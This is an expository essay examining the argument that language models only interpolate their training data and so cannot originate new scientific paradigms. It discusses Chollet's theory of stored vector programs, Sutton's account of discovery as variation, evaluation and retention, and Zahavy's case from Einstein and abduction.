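# Interpolation and Extrapolation in Neural Models: Can Language Models Go Beyond Their Training Data?

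## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, over and over, what comes next, after training on a very large body of mostly human writing. Models of this kind now write software and prove theorems, and their success has sharpened an older question about neural networks: can they do more than fill the gaps between the examples they learned from? Statisticians call filling such gaps interpolation, and going past the edge of the examples extrapolation. Some critics hold that language models only interpolate, and they draw a conclusion about science from it:

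1. A language model only interpolates its training data.
2. A new paradigm, meaning a new basic framework for a field, lies outside what interpolation can reach.
3. Search and reinforcement learning, the main additions to plain text prediction, do not change this.
4. So such models cannot originate a new paradigm.

These steps come from several writers, not all of whom accept every step. François Chollet, who began the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, stated step 1 when he wrote that models "work via memorization and interpolation". Willison (2024) quoted those words seven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, combine steps 1 and 2, claiming that a model cannot reliably leave the convex hull of its training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training points) and that novel discovery requires leaving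 it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues for step 2 from the history of general relativity, and The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports his case for step 3. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and a scoring routine keeps the best, needs an error signal that it can reduce gradually, and Zahavy points out that Einstein had no such signal.

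Step 1 raises the questions of what interpolation means when each example has thousands of dimensions, and whether a network that has learned a rule keeps applying it outside the range of its examples. Step 2 depends on whether recombining existing knowledge can produce a new framework, and on how anyone would recognize one. Step 3 depends on what a model gains from trying many answers and checking them automatically, either while in use or during further training. The conclusion can also be tested directly, on unfamiliar puzzles and on problems that no human had solved. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that in late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that computers can solve certain hard problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The two researchers who proposed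 it are helping to organize an independent review.

### How developers make a language model

Training begins with text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is a mathematical function with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights; it takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. At 0.9 it would be about 0.11. Over a collection of N tokens, the quantity to minimize is

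L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this across the whole collection.

The penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the source of the text. It doesn't measure whether the text is true, which is why step 1 looks plausible. The network may still do more than store and blend its training text. If that text contains enough sums, a network with limited capacity can lower its penalty further by learning to add than by memorizing answers.

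At the end of this stage, the network is a base model, trained only to predict text. Given "What is 17 + 25?", it may answer 42, or it may continue with "What is 31 + 12?", because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Developers then refine the base model, usually starting with examples of good answers. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability increasingly come from this later training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. With verifiable rewards, an automatic check scores the attempts. For example, a developer might ask the model to solve 3x + 7 = 22, sample sixteen attempts and have a short program substitute each answer into the equation. Training then makes the attempts that ended in 5 more likely.

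At this stage the model learns from text that it wrote itself. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) point out in *Nothing from Something* that the best open theorem-proving models depend on large amounts of synthetic training data, and that models now produce and supervise such training themselves. So "its training data" in step 1 no longer means only text that people wrote.

The model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. In plain use, it draws a token from its probabilities, adds the token to the text and repeats. With search, a surrounding program asks the model for many candidates, tests them and asks it to build on the best. For example, someone who wants a faster sorting program can ask the model for a hundred versions, time them all and then ask for variations on the fastest.

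Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks plain generation lacks this testing. He considers systems that have it, such as the Go program AlphaGo and the theorem prover AlphaProof, capable of true discovery, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He therefore accepts something like step 1 for plain generation and rejects step 3. It matters a good deal which systems the argument covers, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that developers have widely adopted extra computing at the time of use. This includes long written reasoning as well as search.

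### Inside and outside the training distribution

Suppose a developer trains a small network on a million sums, and a program generates each sum by picking two four-digit numbers at random. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which the program produces each possible sum, and the training data are the million sums sampled from it. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so the training data cover just over one per cent of them.

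Generalization is correct performance on examples that the training data did not include. The network has generalized if it gives 7,674 for 4,718 + 2,956 and that sum was not in the training sample. An input is out of distribution if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never. A sum of two thirty-digit numbers is out of distribution here, because the program picks only four-digit numbers. Since rarity is a matter of degree, an input can be more or less out of distribution.

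Nobody can write down the source of internet text so neatly, and it is hard to establish what a model's training data did or did not contain. Zeng and colleagues wanted a network with no exposure to arithmetic, so they filtered an open collection of web text. They turned most numbers into words and discarded documents that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45.1% of the documents. This difficulty is one reason much of the evidence on extrapolation comes from small networks that researchers train from scratch, and applying those results to commercial models requires care.

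### Three senses of "beyond the training data"

The phrase "beyond their training data" can refer to a new output, an unfamiliar input or a new concept. In a 2023 talk, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction when he ranked creativity in AI as interpolation, extrapolation and invention. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) starts from this ranking.

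An output is new if the training data do not contain it. The sum 4,718 + 2,956 = 7,674 can be a new output, and so is almost any long sentence a model writes. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) define a scientific discovery as a true statement absent from the training data. They follow earlier work in separating arbitrary facts, such as a novel's year of publication, from facts that follow from rules, such as 2.345754 < 8.754. A model can learn an arbitrary fact only if its training data contain it, but it can get the inequality right even if they do not. They argue that discoveries often fit neither description, because the data make a candidate plausible without settling whether it is true. A model that proposes such candidates must therefore also propose falsehoods. If half the candidates are true, it proposes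 one falsehood for every discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. They scored the models on exact matches with results that came after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models recovered some of these results, and recovered more when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. This shows that models can produce new outputs that are true, though the formulas were all answers to questions that materials scientists already knew how to ask.

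An unfamiliar input, such as the thirty-digit sum, is harder for the model. The rule for carrying digits is the same at any length, so a child who has learned column addition can slowly work out the longer sum, but networks often cannot. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) describes a standard version of this test, in which models train on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and are evaluated on lengths from 20 to 60. It notes that ordinary transformers, the network design behind most language models, struggle with the test unless researchers add explicit hints about digit positions. The failure also depends on what else the network has learned. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained only on short sums failed on longer ones, while networks also trained on longer examples of a related task could add longer numbers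 too, often up to the length of the related task's examples.

A new concept is an idea that cannot be expressed within the framework of the training data. Imagine training text from a culture that has only the counting numbers and always subtracts the smaller from the larger. In that arithmetic, 3 − 5 has no answer, because no counting number added to 5 gives 3. Diophantus of Alexandria was in this position around 300 CE. According to NRICH's *The History of Negative Numbers*, he met a problem equivalent to 4 = 4x + 20, whose solution is −4, and called the result absurd. The obstacle was what Greek mathematicians accepted as a number, since Chinese mathematicians had by then used negative numbers for centuries, with red rods for positive coefficients and black for negative, as the University of Texas at Austin's *History of Negative Numbers* records.

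Zeng and colleagues connect this kind of step with a dispute between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Piaget held that children move from weaker systems of concepts to stronger ones. Fodor thought such learning impossible, since a learner cannot form a hypothesis that its present concepts cannot express. The construction of negative numbers suggests a partial answer. Mathematicians can build them from counting numbers alone, by letting the pair (3, 5) stand for −2, treating (a, b) and (c, d) as the same number whenever a + d = b + c, and adding pairs term by term. The only new part is the decision to count a pair as a number, so Fodor's puzzle becomes how a learner arrives at that decision.

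Zeng and colleagues used zero to test whether networks could take such a step. They trained networks on 10,000 sums of single digits, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. They left out every sum with zero as a term or as the answer, but kept negative answers and the digit 0 at the end of numbers like 10. The test sums included 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. None of the networks generalized to zero, and neither did two open models with a billion weights each.

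A network that had first trained on ordinary text got more than 60% of the zero problems right when 64 of the 10,000 training sums involved zero, and more than 90% when 1,024 did. Prior training on language roughly halved the number of examples a network needed. The main networks were at most the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and they answered without any written reasoning, so their failure is weak evidence about current systems. The test also mixes two of the senses, because 2 + 6 + 0 is both an unfamiliar input and a problem that requires a new concept.

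The argument works only if "beyond the training data" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2, and each possible meaning creates a problem. If interpolating means never giving a new output, step 1 is false, since a model can solve a sum that wasn't in its training data. If it means failing on unfamiliar inputs, step 1 is a testable claim with mixed evidence, but step 2 becomes doubtful, because a new paradigm need not start from unfamiliar inputs. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that special relativity at first explained the known measurements about as well as Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory. The two theories differed in their concepts. If interpolating means being unable to form a new concept, step 2 is true almost by definition, but step 1 assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove.

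An experiment by Kimuya and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse these senses. They had a language model write scripts that generate voltage and current readings for a short circuit across diodes, and compared the output with real measurements. The generated readings were too clean, obeying Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while the real ones scattered by about 6 × 10⁻³. Even with the full laboratory procedure in the prompt, the model kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' characteristic behaviour does not appear. They conclude that they have found a structural boundary of language models. But they tested only one circuit, and they place it outside the convex hull largely because standard texts seldom cover it. A rarely covered circuit can still lie inside the hull. Fabricating sensor readings without a sensor is also not much like proposing a theory.

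### Paradigms and automated AI research

A paradigm is the set of concepts, methods and standards that a field shares at a given time. The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the word this meaning in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that a paradigm supplies the puzzles that scientists normally work on.

Asimov Press illustrates the worry about AI with William Farr, a physician who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and believed that bad air caused disease. He thought the clustering of deaths on low ground confirmed this, but the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. A model trained on his records might have predicted deaths better than he did and still never have discovered that germs cause cholera. This thought experiment is weaker than it seems, because Farr was human and also drew the wrong conclusion from those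 records. If the limit lies in the data, it applies to people too until someone collects different data.

The present paradigm in AI research is, roughly, to train large transformers on text and refine them with reinforcement learning. AI tools already do some of the work within this paradigm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists writing training code, designing hardware and generating synthetic data among their routine uses. If the argument holds, such tools can speed up this work but cannot find the next paradigm.

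How much that matters depends on whether AI needs a new approach. The newsletter Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both think making present models larger will not be enough. If they and the four-step argument are both right, automated research would accelerate towards a limit that only people could raise.

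Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a reason to expect less delay than this suggests. Language models still improve with more computing power, so the ceiling may not be close. Companies spent most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They have now done that, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly train it at full size. On that view, step 4 could be true and still cause little delay, since people would have to find the new approach only once.

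## Chollet's case that language models interpolate stored programs

François Chollet has defended step 1, the claim that a language model only interpolates its training data, in the most detail. He created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, and spent nine years at Google before founding the laboratory Ndea. He published a first version of the theory in 2017, when networks could label photographs but not hold a conversation, and later extended it to language models.

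### Why networks generalize

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet starts with images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, and each pixel has one of 256 shades, so there are 256^784 possible images, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. Almost all of these images look like static. The ones that look like handwriting occupy a tiny, structured region. A slightly altered 3 is still a 3, and a series of small changes can turn a 3 into an 8 while every image along the way still looks like handwriting.

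Mathematicians call such a region a manifold, a surface of few dimensions inside a space of many that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. Chollet holds that all natural data, including faces, voices and language, lie on manifolds. A network that has learned the shape of a manifold can handle a new example by moving along the surface between known examples, which is called manifold interpolation. This differs from averaging the examples, since the pixel-by-pixel average of a 3 and an 8 is usually a smudge rather than a digit. Chollet's claim is therefore distinct from the claim that models cannot leave the convex hull of their training data, which contains every such average.

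Chollet attributes generalization more to the data than to the network. If someone shuffles the labels on the digit images, so that they are unrelated to the pictures, even a fairly small network can learn to reproduce them, but it then does no better on new images than it did before training. He concludes that a network can fit anything but generalizes only when the structure of the data allows it. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, which requires a function without jumps, so the network amounts to a smooth curve in a space of many dimensions. Training bends this curve towards the data, and at some point, before the network begins to memorize single examples, the curve roughly follows the manifold.

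The curve is reliable only where the training points are dense. Suppose the true relation is y = x², and the training points are at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Straight lines between neighbouring points give 6.5 at x = 2.5, where the true value is 6.25. Spacing the points 0.1 apart over the same range cuts the error midway between neighbours from 0.25 to 0.0025. The extra points help much less outside that range. Extending the last line to x = 10, where the true value is 100, gives 44 with the widely spaced points and 50.3 with the closely spaced ones.

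Chollet calls success near the training points local generalization. He contrasts it with extreme generalization, which is adapting to a new situation with little or no new data. *The limitations of deep learning* (Chollet, 2017) illustrates the difference with a Moon landing. Chollet wrote that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few. The comparison is a little unfair, since the engineers could draw on centuries of astronomy and many failed rockets.

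He also argues that smooth curves suit perception but are bad at exact procedures. His main example is addition, where the carry jumps from 0 to 1 when a column's sum goes from 9 to 10. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but never perfect, and large language models that cannot run code get only about 70% of additions right. Chollet does not name the models or the length of the numbers, so it is hard to know whether the figure still holds for models that write out their working.

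His observation about addition is stronger than his explanation of it. Column totals are whole numbers, so no total ever falls between 9 and 10, and a continuous function can equal 0 at one and 1 at the other. For a total s, the function

max(0, s − 9) − max(0, s − 10)

gives the correct carry for every whole number from 0 to 19, and a network can compute it with two units of the most common kind. Smoothness therefore doesn't prevent a network from carrying digits exactly. Chollet leaves room for this when he adds that a suitable network may exist and still be impossible to learn. That makes the limit a claim about training, which experiments can check.

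### Language models as stores of programs

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet (2023) extends the theory to language. He begins with word2vec, which Google researchers built in 2013. It gave each word a vector, or list of numbers, and placed words that often occur together close to one another. The researchers then found that, with these vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen". Adding one fixed vector, "woman" minus "man", thus worked as a small function that turned male nouns into their female equivalents, although nobody had trained the system to do this.

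In Chollet's view, a large language model contains millions of much more complicated functions of this kind, which he calls vector programs. A prompt selects one and supplies its inputs. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite in the style of" select the program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

The store of programs is also continuous. Each layer of a transformer mixes the vectors of the layer before to make its own, so intermediate points have intermediate meanings. A slightly different prompt, such as "lyrically rephrase this text", leads to a neighbouring program that behaves almost the same way. A user can reach points between two programs, where the model does something that no training example showed. Chollet accepts that people can therefore get more out of a model than its developers put in, though some of what they get will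 be false.

In 2023 Chollet described the database as only a mental model and recommended keeping others in mind. He is less cautious in the textbook, where he writes that when a language model seems to pick up a skill from a few examples in the prompt, the evidence is overwhelming that it is fetching a function it memorized during training. He adds that the weights do not change during use, and that a fixed database can only return what is in it.

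The last step doesn't follow. A computer's processor also has a fixed set of instructions, and programmers make it do new things by putting those instructions in a new order. Whether a language model can do something similar with its stored functions depends on how it combines them, and its fixed weights don't settle the question.

### A familiar puzzle and an altered one

Many web pages include the question "Which is heavier, a kilogram of steel or a kilogram of feathers?" The expected answer is that they weigh the same. If Chollet is right, a model trained on these pages stores a function that amounts to "when the question compares steel with feathers, answer that they weigh the same". The familiar question selects this function, which gives the correct answer.

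If the question instead compares ten kilograms of steel with one of feathers, nearly all the words stay the same, so the new prompt lies close to the old one and selects the same function. That function has no step that uses the numbers, so the model would be expected to answer that they weigh the same, whereas a model that compared the weights would choose the steel. Chollet reports that ChatGPT did give the wrong answer for a few months after its release in late 2022.

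It later got the question right. Chollet attributes this to special repairs, since more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and writing better answers for training. He also claims that a small change to a repaired question brings the error back. Researchers can test this claim by writing new variants of old puzzles after a model's training has ended. If the model does as well on those as on the originals, the repairs must have taught it something more general than a list of answers.

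Even that result would not refute most of the theory, as a second puzzle shows. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Chollet says that models usually answered correctly for values common online, such as N = 3 and M = 2, but soon failed with others. The riddle became known in 2024, before models that write out long reasoning were common, so these failures come from an older generation of models.

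Suppose a model has learned the answer for N = 3 and M = 2, and someone then asks about N = 4 and M = 7. A model that stored only the answer gives 3. If it stored the rule "add one to the number of sisters", it gives 8. Chollet counts both as retrieval, because the model memorized the rule just as it could have memorized the answer. He reserves the term "reasoning" for cases in which a system assembles the rule itself, such as solving ax + b = c after learning only to add, subtract, multiply and divide. Someone who sees only the correct answer cannot tell whether the system retrieved it or reasoned.

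### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's definition of intelligence reflects the same concern with where a skill came from. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI tests, also uses this definition. The definition's terms are priors (what the system has before it learns anything), experience (what it receives in training), and generalization difficulty (how much a task demands beyond what the training examples determine).

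The formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a solution by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and training sequences, a system's intelligence is the average over tasks of

skill × D / (P + E),

where D is the share of the solution that the examples leave open, P the share that the system has from the start and E the share that training supplies.

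Two hypothetical systems learn a board game and end up playing equally well. The shortest good strategy contains 100 units of information, and both systems start with 10 of them. The first system's examples supply 30 units and leave 70 open, so D is 0.7 and P + E is 0.4, which gives a score of 1.75 times the skill. The second system's examples supply the 90 it lacks, so D is 0.1 and P + E is 1, which gives a score of 0.1 times the skill. If the examples supplied all 100 units, D and the score would both be zero, however well the system played.

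This is why Chollet does not count skill as evidence of intelligence when developers obtain it by adding data. More data raises E and lowers D, so the intelligence score falls while performance rises. ARC Prize says unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system itself generalizes.

Nobody can calculate this definition's score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every task. Chollet designed the first ARC puzzles as a substitute, basing them on knowledge that people have more or less from birth so that extra study would not help much.

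The larger question for the four-step argument is whether discovery needs this kind of efficiency. A new field has no large collection of solved examples, so a system can't become skilled in it by training on them, which supports Chollet's view. But a system that wastes most of its attempts would score badly on this definition and could still find something new, if each attempt took few resources and it could recognize a good one.

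### Program search as the remedy

Chollet thinks machines could overcome these limits with a different design. In a 2025 talk, which The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* summarizes, he distinguished two kinds of abstraction. Pattern-based abstraction groups things by measurable similarity, as when a network places two photographs of cats close together. Program-based abstraction finds the same structure in things that look different. For example, sorting names alphabetically and sorting parcels by weight use the same procedure. He argued that deep learning is good at the first kind but unreliable at the second, and that intelligence needs both.

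Chollet has long wanted to combine neural networks with program search. In *The future of deep learning*, Chollet (2017) pointed to AlphaGo, in which programmers wrote the search procedure by hand and networks learned only parts of the system, such as how to judge positions. He hoped that future systems would learn every part. In his 2025 version, a system extracts reusable functions from large amounts of data and keeps them in a library. For a new task, a network suggests promising functions, and a search assembles them into a program. The system can add new functions to the library as it solves more tasks.

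The network's suggestions matter because there are so many possible programs. A library of 1,000 functions allows 10^15 sequences of five, and a computer that tested a million of them every second would need more than thirty years. If the network narrows the choice to ten functions at each step, only 100,000 sequences remain, and the same computer could test them in a tenth of a second. But if the right function is not among those ten, the search will never try it, and this is most likely to happen on the most unfamiliar tasks.

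Chollet therefore rejects step 3, at least for systems that use the right kind of search. He also thinks some existing systems search this way. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, he speculated that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, and he credited it with an ability to adapt that earlier GPT models lacked, as Willison recorded at the time. His case for step 1 thus applies only to models that answer without search.

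### Howard and LeCun

Jeremy Howard, who teaches the fast.ai course and did influential early work on language models in 2018, holds a similar view with a reservation. In an episode of the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* released on 3 March 2026, he said that language models are good at combining things they remember but cannot extrapolate outside their training distribution. He compared them to a curve that runs off in wild directions where the data end. But he does not think anyone knows the limits of recombination, because the training distribution is so large and its parts can be combined in so many ways.

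Howard's main example was a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a computer. Anthropic had its model Claude write one in Rust, another programming language, without access to the source code of existing compilers. Howard considers this a kind of translation, because the training data already contained LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and much software based on it. LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, had told him that Claude's compiler repeated a design choice that Lattner regards as his own mistake and that no other compiler shares. This is good evidence that the model drew on LLVM, but weaker evidence about the rest of the compiler, and people who write compilers also study earlier ones.

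Howard also said that several times a day in his own research, a model goes from very clever to ignorant of basic facts, and he takes this as a sign that it has left its training distribution. But he identifies the edge of the distribution by the failure it is supposed to explain. The model may instead lack information that Howard has, such as what he has already tried and why it didn't work. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to decide which requests lie outside the distribution before trying them, and then give the model the missing background.

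Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has gone further. On 30 September 2026, the Spanish technology site Xataka quoted him as saying that a language model can seem like a companion with a doctorate but is really a system with enormous memory and retrieval ability that does not invent new solutions. Xataka took the remark from an older interview on the *Big Technology Podcast* and did not give the interview's date. It took place no earlier than October 2024, because LeCun was dismissing the idea of "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, a phrase from an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published that month. The remark may therefore not reflect LeCun's view of the models of autumn 2026.

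LeCun's supporting argument compares the data that models and children learn from. A typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person around 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. He says that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch, and that text is therefore a poor substitute for experience of the world. Raw volume is a rough measure, though, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. If the argument holds, it shows that models lack a certain kind of knowledge, not that they can only retrieve.

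### What would refute the theory

Chollet made a prediction in 2017 that has since been tested. He imagined millions of product descriptions, each paired with the code that engineers had written from it. Even with all that data, he wrote, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the right code. He listed programming and the scientific method among the things that need reasoning and are therefore out of reach for such models. Claude's compiler is hard to reconcile with this prediction. Coding systems run and test what they write, which gives them a form of search, but neural networks still produce the code.

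A defender of the theory can reply, as Howard does, that much programming turned out to be retrieval and recombination. This saves the theory, but if programming needs less reasoning than Chollet thought in 2017, the same may be true of other work on his list, including parts of science. A model's inability to reason in his sense would then no longer show that it can't do that work.

The theory also needs a definition of familiarity that does not depend on whether the model succeeds. Chollet writes that whether a model solves a problem depends entirely on how familiar the problem is, not on its difficulty. Researchers could test this claim, taken literally, by estimating how often similar problems appear in the training text and comparing the model's performance on hard, common problems with its performance on easy, rare ones. If they judge familiarity by whether the model solved the problem,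 no result can count against the claim.

In simple cases, interpolating between programs is clearly different from writing a new one. For example, one function might reverse a list and another might double each number in it. Applied to 3, 1, 2, the first gives 2, 1, 3 and the second gives 6, 2, 4. The midpoint of these outputs is 4, 1.5, 3.5. Applying the functions in sequence gives 4, 2, 6, which is the output of a new program that combines the two.

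By this standard, some of Chollet's own examples go beyond interpolation. He describes answering the prompt "How do you sort a list in Python? Answer like a pirate" as retrieving a piece of knowledge and then running a style program on it, which is a sequence of two steps. He also describes reasoning as assembling new programs from existing parts. The two processes then differ only in how long the sequence is and whether the system has to discover the right order or has seen similar sequences before, and Chollet does not say where retrieval ends.

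Researchers who train a small network themselves know which sequences of functions are new to it. They can teach it a dozen functions and some of the possible pairs, then test it on the pairs and longer sequences they left out. Success would show that a network can assemble programs without a separate search, but not that large language models do this on unfamiliar problems.

Chollet's emphasis on efficiency suggests a test that also works on large models. Researchers can invent an arbitrary procedure after a model's training has ended, show the model a few examples, and measure its accuracy on inputs increasingly unlike them. If the model is interpolating between the examples, its accuracy should fall steadily with distance. If it has worked out the procedure, it should be about as accurate on distant inputs as on close ones, apart from errors caused by longer calculations.

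## Sutton and Zahavy on what imitation cannot supply

Chollet's argument depends on the shape of data and the limits of fitting a smooth curve to it. Richard Sutton and Tom Zahavy argue for limits that would remain whatever shape the data had. Sutton thinks a model trained only to imitate examples cannot tell which of its own ideas are good. Zahavy, who worked on AlphaProof at Google DeepMind, thinks language models lack a kind of inference that new theories require.

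### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

Sutton starts *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from June 2026, with an old joke about a referee who calls a paper novel and good, then explains that no part of it is both. He thinks this describes generative AI, which learns to produce output resembling its examples. Output that follows the training data gets its quality from the people who wrote the data, while departures from the data are random, so they are new but there is no particular reason to expect them to be right.

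Sutton describes discovery as trying many things and keeping what works, which requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. In evolution, mutation supplies the variants, survival and reproduction evaluate them, and inheritance retains the successful ones. Sutton credits the idea to earlier writers, including the psychologist Donald Campbell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His own contribution is to apply it to deep learning. Backpropagation, which computes how to adjust a network's weights, is deterministic, so the only variation comes from the random initial weights. A trained language model varies its output by sampling each token, but learning to predict text gives it no way to evaluate the results while it is in use, so it can't pick out the good ideas and keep them.

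The evaluation can come from outside the model, as when someone asks for twenty pictures and picks the best, and so makes a discovery together with the program. The evaluation can also come from an objective, such as checkmate in chess or a valid proof in mathematics. Sutton thinks only systems with an explicit goal of this kind can discover things on their own. His list of systems that already do so includes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run the code it writes. He adds that developers have extended some language models beyond pure imitation. He rejects step 3 because search and reinforcement learning are two of his main examples of discovery.

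The joke overstates Sutton's case, because training data and chance are not the only sources of an output. A model that has learned to add can get an unseen sum right without luck. Sutton says later in the speech that useful variation is always partly informed, as when a good scientist chooses which theories to test. A weaker claim is more plausible, that a model may produce a good idea among a hundred candidates with nothing to show which one it is.

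AlphaFold fits Sutton's argument least well of the systems on his list. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind trained it mainly on experimentally determined structures, and it predicts a new protein's shape without testing the prediction against the real protein. By Sutton's description this is learning from examples, yet many of the predictions are both new and correct. AlphaFold does estimate how reliable each part of a prediction is, and a defender of Sutton could call that evaluation. But it learned to make these estimates from examples too, and a language model also assigns a probability to every token it produces.

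A better way to separate AlphaFold from language models is by what their training examples record. Protein structures are measurements of nature, so a system that imitates them well comes close to the truth, whereas text also contains people's mistakes and inventions. This difference has nothing to do with Sutton's three steps of variation, evaluation and retention. He must either remove AlphaFold from his list and accept that a system without those steps can be novel and good at once, or keep it and accept that learning from examples is sometimes enough for discovery. His account is safer for problems without many measured answers, which include most questions about new theories.

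### Can a language model evaluate ideas?

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested both parts of the process Sutton describes. They had five language models propose methods for 12 scientific tasks, such as predicting brain activity and planning spacecraft trajectories, and ran the code for each proposal to see how well it worked. They then had several judges rank 5,783 proposals, so that the lowest-ranked could be discarded without testing.

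One judge was a language model trained on the results of 40,733 other proposals for the same tasks. When it discarded half the proposals, it kept 82% of the most useful 5%, compared with about 50% for a random choice. Models that were only prompted to judge the proposals did much worse, and showing them four similar proposals with their results did not noticeably help. This supports Sutton, since learning from what worked gave better judgement than general training did. But the better judge also learned from examples, with outcomes attached, and it needed thousands of them on the same tasks, so we can infer little from this result about a problem that nobody has tried before.

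Sutton says that discovery corresponds to the uninformed part of variation. Xu and colleagues tested something similar by giving models less information about a task while they were thinking of ideas, and the full description only when they wrote the code. On scales from 0 to 1, average originality rose from 0.926 to 0.955 and non-obviousness from 0.609 to 0.713. The average usefulness of the best 1% rose from 0.524 to 0.571, but with standard errors of about 0.04 this gain may be due to chance. Originality here means that the models seldom proposed the same idea twice, so scientists may well have already thought of an idea that scores as original.

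### Deduction, induction and abduction

All of this assumes that ideas can be evaluated against something. Zahavy argues that this may not be true of the most important discoveries, and that the difficulty begins earlier, with how anyone arrives at the idea. He uses a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which he explains by comparing a rule to a function in a computer program.

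Deduction applies a rule to a case, so the rule "double the number and add one" turns 3 into 7. Induction works out the rule from cases and their results, such as 1 giving 3, 2 giving 5 and 3 giving 7. Abduction starts from a surprising result and looks for something that would explain it. If the rule is known and the result is 7, the explanation is that the input was 3. A doctor who infers measles from a rash reasons the same way. Only deduction guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion.

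Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. According to The Decoder, he also accepts that they can choose the most plausible explanation from a set of known ones, as a doctor does. He argues that they cannot do manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for arriving at a hypothesis by acting on a real or imagined model of the situation. Zahavy is interested in cases where this produces an explanation that nobody has yet put into words or symbols.

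The line between induction and abduction is less clear than the example suggests, because Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule as abduction. He classes the ARC puzzles as abduction since two to five examples are too few for statistics. On that reading, the difference is partly the amount of data, and a model that infers a rule from three examples already performs abduction. His claim that models are "structurally incapable" of the jump therefore depends on manipulative abduction.

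### Einstein without an error signal

His evidence is the origin of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, a body's gravitational mass m_g determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, and its inertial mass m_i how strongly it resists being moved. Its acceleration in a gravitational field of strength g is

a = (m_g / m_i) g.

All bodies fall at the same rate only if their gravitational and inertial masses are always in the same proportion. Newton confirmed this to about one part in a thousand with pendulums, and by Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory did not explain why the proportion is always the same.

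The one known failure of Newton's theory of gravity was tiny. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicts, which is roughly a hundredth of a degree in the time the planet travels some 150,000 degrees around the Sun. Astronomers blamed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a learner driven by prediction error would have found almost nothing to correct and would also have proposed an unseen planet. The best-known evidence for Einstein's theory, the bending of starlight by the Sun, came only after he had published the theory.

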